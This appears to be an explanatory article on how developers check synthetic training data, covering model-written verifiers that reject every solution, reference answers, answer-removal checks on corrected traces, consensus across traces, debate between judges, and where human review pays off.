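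When a task has no tests, a model can write a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects solutions to that task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 solutions of known quality. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
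|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Judge models that read a text and give a verdict usually show the opposite pattern. In records from nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the mistaken rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

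These verifiers usually imposed a condition that the task did not contain. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's list of allowed tools left out a harmless lookup that the task permitted. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because each used the lookup. The model had tested its verifier on its own solution, which also omitted the lookup, but even that test never passed. In a shopping task, another verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because it did not count headphones as an office item. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

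Verifiers that reject everything also inflate the rejection figures. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, about a third rejected every solution. If the same share did so in the main results, the other verifiers would have accepted up to about 8% of the invalid solutions, rather than the 5.4% that the table implies.

In a training pipeline, a verifier like this removes all the examples of a task. The remaining data would contain too many simple function calls, because the verifiers accepted on average 79% of valid solutions for those, but only 40% for code changes and 28% for tasks that alter an environment, such as a customer's account.

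Running each verifier on a known correct solution would expose any that reject everything. Yin and colleagues also recommend testing each verifier on other solutions the task allows, since it can accept its author's solution and reject the alternatives. Existing benchmarks need such tests too. Yin and colleagues had to exclude 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the original materials, including 35 where the software counted skipped tests as passed.

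### References that cover the reasoning

A reference answer lets a judge confirm the result, but it may not help the judge find a wrong step. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find three types of error in solutions, both with and without being shown the correct answer. Seeing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and led to a negligible improvement in the other.

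A reference is more useful when it explains the answer. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes a filter for training examples about security flaws in code. The judge compares the teacher model's account of the cause with details of the known flaw, so a teacher that labels the code unsafe for the wrong reason should fail. When the code is safe, there is no cause to compare, so the judge can only confirm that the teacher found no flaw.

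For some subjects, the source text can serve as the reference. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) built 1,915 examples of legal reasoning from Canadian federal law. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the questions, and a Nemotron model answered them with the text of the law in its prompt. GLM-5.2, from a third model family, was the judge.

Before the judge saw an answer, a program checked whether every quotation in it appeared in the law. The program ignored differences in spacing and punctuation, and it accepted a quotation joined from separate passages if each piece appeared word for word. It removed a question if any part of a quotation was missing from the law.

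The quotation check catches invented law without relying on a model, but it does not test whether the quoted law settles the case. In one example, an embassy buys a house for visiting diplomats. Section 4(1) of the act bars non-Canadians from buying residential property, but section 4(4) exempts foreign states that buy it for diplomatic purposes. An answer that quotes only section 4(1) and concludes that the purchase was illegal would pass the check.

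The judge's instructions address this kind of error. The judge must analyze the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, so that a confident conclusion is less likely to sway it. A developer could enforce this order by withholding the conclusion until the judge has written its own analysis. The judge then scores four qualities, including whether the answer deals with all the provisions that apply, and must name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. A score of 2 or below on any quality removes the example.

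The judge evaluated only a sample of the examples, and the rest stayed in the data set. A Canadian legal expert had agreed to review some of them but did not finish in time. As a result, only the quotations have been checked in most of the data.

Checking the training quotations did not make the student's quotations more accurate. With the statute in the prompt, the student, Qwen3-4B, produced 57 quotations before training and 344 after it, over the same 195 questions. The share that Xu and colleagues could not trace to the statute hardly changed (21.1% before and 19.5% after). Without the statute, 83.2% of the trained model's quotations were untraceable. A pipeline that uses the student's output would need to check its quotations too.

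### Removing the answer

Some checks test the trace directly, including one that Rao and colleagues developed for corrected solutions. Their model attempts a problem twice. If both attempts fail, the pipeline gives the model a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. Because the model has the answer, it can easily write steps that do not lead to it. To test for this, the pipeline removes the final answer and has the model produce it again from the problem and the remaining steps. The solution stays in the data only if the new answer matches the correct one.

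This should catch the faulty tank trace if the program deletes the final 20, because the trace then ends with "60 − 30 =" and a model that continues from there should write 30, which fails the check. If the program deletes only a closing line such as "Answer: 20 litres", the trace still contains "60 − 30 = 20" and will probably pass.

The model can also ignore the steps and solve the problem itself. This is likely for a problem as easy as the tank problem, but less likely for problems the model has just failed twice. A developer can test for this by giving the model the problem without the steps. If the model still finds the answer, the check reveals little about the trace.

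Leaving out this check lowered the average mathematics score of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.2 to 21.0. Scores varied by about half a point between runs, so the benefit is probably real but small. In Rao and colleagues' test with false reference answers, their full method produced a solution matching the false answer 4.9% of the time, far less often than the search with 16 attempts.

The benefit also depended on the training method. The scores above come from training on pairs of one corrected and one failed solution. Training on the corrected solutions alone lowered the model's score from 17.9 to 11.0. A solution can therefore pass the check and still be unsuitable for ordinary fine-tuning.

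### Keeping the steps that traces share

Ling and colleagues sample five traces for each problem and combine them, on the theory that correct steps recur and mistakes vary. They first remove the steps whose wording has the least in common with the others. A model then maps how the remaining steps depend on each other, and a program drops connections with too little support across the traces. Finally, the model writes a new trace from what is left.

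If four tank traces contain 5 × 8 = 40 and one contains 5 × 8 = 30, checking for agreement between traces should remove the wrong step, but it keeps that step if most of the traces contain it. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can amplify errors on hard problems, where traces often share the same mistake. The check could also remove steps from an unusual but valid method because no other trace uses it.

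The experiments measured how accurately GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered questions, and did not include training a student model on the new traces. The method had the highest accuracy in seven of eight tests. On a set of olympiad problems, Gemini's accuracy was 73.4% with this method and 65.8% with the next best one.

Agreement between traces explains only part of this. Starting from one trace instead of five lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 6.1 points in seven of eight tests and raised it slightly in the other. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reorganising and rewriting the solution. The new trace is also generated text, so a developer would still have to check it before training on it.

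### Debate before judges

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate to check generated examples for classifiers that detect violations of a company's rules. Each example has an intended label, such as "contains health advice". An advocate always defends that label, and two judges vote on it, read the others' arguments and vote again. The pipeline accepts the example if both judges agree with the label in either round. Otherwise, the generator uses their objections to rewrite the example. GPT-5 mini plays every role.

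A classifier trained on the debated examples was right 85% of the time on a test with human labels. Accuracy was 58% with unchecked examples and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. The comparison does not include two judges voting without an advocate, so the benefit could come from requiring agreement rather than from the debate. An advocate that never concedes might also lead a judge to drop a correct objection.

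Debate has not been tested on traces in the same way. Mazza and Levi checked labels and did not use the generator's reasoning for training. For the faulty tank trace, a judge could object that 5 × 8 is 40, and the advocate would have no good reply. A missing step would be harder to judge, because the advocate could supply it during the debate and persuade the judges to accept a trace that lacks it.

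### How open-model developers divide the work

The technical reports on two open models, Nemotron 3.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, describe pipelines in which programs check what they can and models judge the rest. This splits the examples between the two kinds of check instead of applying both to each example. If a program accepts a trace's answer, a judge model may never check the reasoning, which can still be wrong.

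In *RubricHub* (2026), a program marks the criteria in a rubric that it can verify, and a model marks the rest. For a tank trace, a program could check that the answer is 20 and has a unit, while the model would decide whether each step follows. Developers use the rubric first to select answers from several generators for fine-tuning, and later as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reusing the rubric saves effort, but if it overlooks a fault, the student trains on examples with that fault and then earns rewards for repeating it.

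A judge can also use tools to gather evidence for a criterion. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which concerns rewards and not data filters, limits how much the judge can do this. Once the judge reaches the limit, it must finish from the response alone and may not claim to have verified anything. A required property without enough evidence counts as unmet. In a filter, this rule would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

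### Two checks in numbers

Suppose a generator produces 100,000 candidates, of which 70,000 are sound. A judge accepts 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. The developer then adds a second check that keeps 90% of the sound examples the judge accepted. The table compares two possible outcomes.

| Stage | Sound | Flawed | Residual error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the judge | 66,500 | 9,000 | 11.9% |
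| After a second check that passes 25% of the remaining flaws | 59,850 | 2,250 | 3.6% |
| After a second check that passes 70% of the remaining flaws | 59,850 | 6,300 | 9.5% |

Both versions of the second check discard 6,650 sound examples, but one removes three quarters of the remaining flaws and the other removes less than a third.

A standard test of the second check might not show which outcome to expect, because it measures the false acceptance rate across all flawed candidates. If that rate is 25%, the check passes 7,500 of the 30,000 flawed candidates. If its errors are unrelated to the judge's, 2,250 of those will be among the 9,000 that the judge missed. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the judge, the number could be 6,300.

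The developer therefore needs to test the second check on flaws the judge has already missed. Experts would have to read about 840 accepted examples to find 100 of these flaws by random sampling. Planting errors and keeping those the judge accepts is quicker but less realistic.

### Where to use human review

Reviewers can rarely read every example. At three minutes each, the 62,100 examples that remain in the better case would take about 3,100 hours to read, and reviewers would find a flaw in roughly one of every 28.

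Reading only the rejected examples takes less time but doesn't make the accepted data cleaner. In the better case, the second check rejects 13,400 examples, about half of them sound. Reading all 13,400 would take 670 hours and increase the number of sound examples by 11%. Generating more candidates would usually cost less, unless the check rejects a particular kind of example that the student needs. Reading a few hundred rejects should be enough to show whether it does.

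In *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), rules and a GPT-4o judge checked generated conversations about tool use, and people reviewed and corrected the roughly 5% that broke a rule or received a low confidence score. This took about 15 hours. Such a review misses flaws that the judge confidently accepts. The most useful result may have been the finding that over 80% of the errors left after the automatic checks were wrong argument values. A developer who knows this can add a check that compares each argument with the request and run it on every later batch.

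Expert time is therefore best spent on work that improves or measures the checks. Before a pipeline runs, experts can write references with explanations for hard problems and give each verifier a correct solution and a permitted alternative. Afterwards, they can audit a random sample of the accepted examples.

### What small training runs can add

A small training run can test whether a filter improves the student model, which an audit cannot do. The run needs a comparison set the same size as the filtered set, since otherwise the amount of data could explain the result. *Arctic-SWE* describes such a comparison between tasks the judge accepted and a set drawn mostly from tasks it rejected. One source had too few rejected tasks, so accepted ones made up 31.5% of its comparison set, which would make the filter look less useful than it was.

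Comparing accepted with rejected examples is a sensitive way to detect whether a judge's verdicts are informative. It exaggerates the practical benefit, though, because a developer without the filter would train on a mixture of both. To decide whether the filter is worth running, it is better to compare the accepted examples with a random sample of the unfiltered candidates. For a second check, the comparison should be with a random sample of the examples that passed the first.

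The run should also use the intended student and training method, because Rao and colleagues' corrected solutions helped in one kind of training and hurt in another. If the developer needs sound reasoning, experts should also read some of the student's traces, because scores on final answers can improve while the reasoning gets worse.
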